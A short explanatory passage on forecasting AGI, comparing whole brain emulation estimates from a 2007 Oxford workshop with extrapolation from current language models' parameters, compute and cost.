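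A precedent helps most when forecasters know how it works and expect the new system to be like it. Whole brain emulation would copy the brain, so participants in a 2007 Oxford workshop could estimate its size. Their estimates covered seven orders of magnitude because they didn't know how much of the brain's detail matters.

Current language models are a better understood precedent, since their developers know every parameter and every step of the training. How close a precedent they are depends on what AGI turns out to be. Forecasters who expect a somewhat larger language model with a better memory can extrapolate its parameter count, training compute and price from the last few models, much as analysts extrapolate the cost of wind turbines. But if they think AGI needs a new idea, they have to guess both its size and when someone will have the idea.
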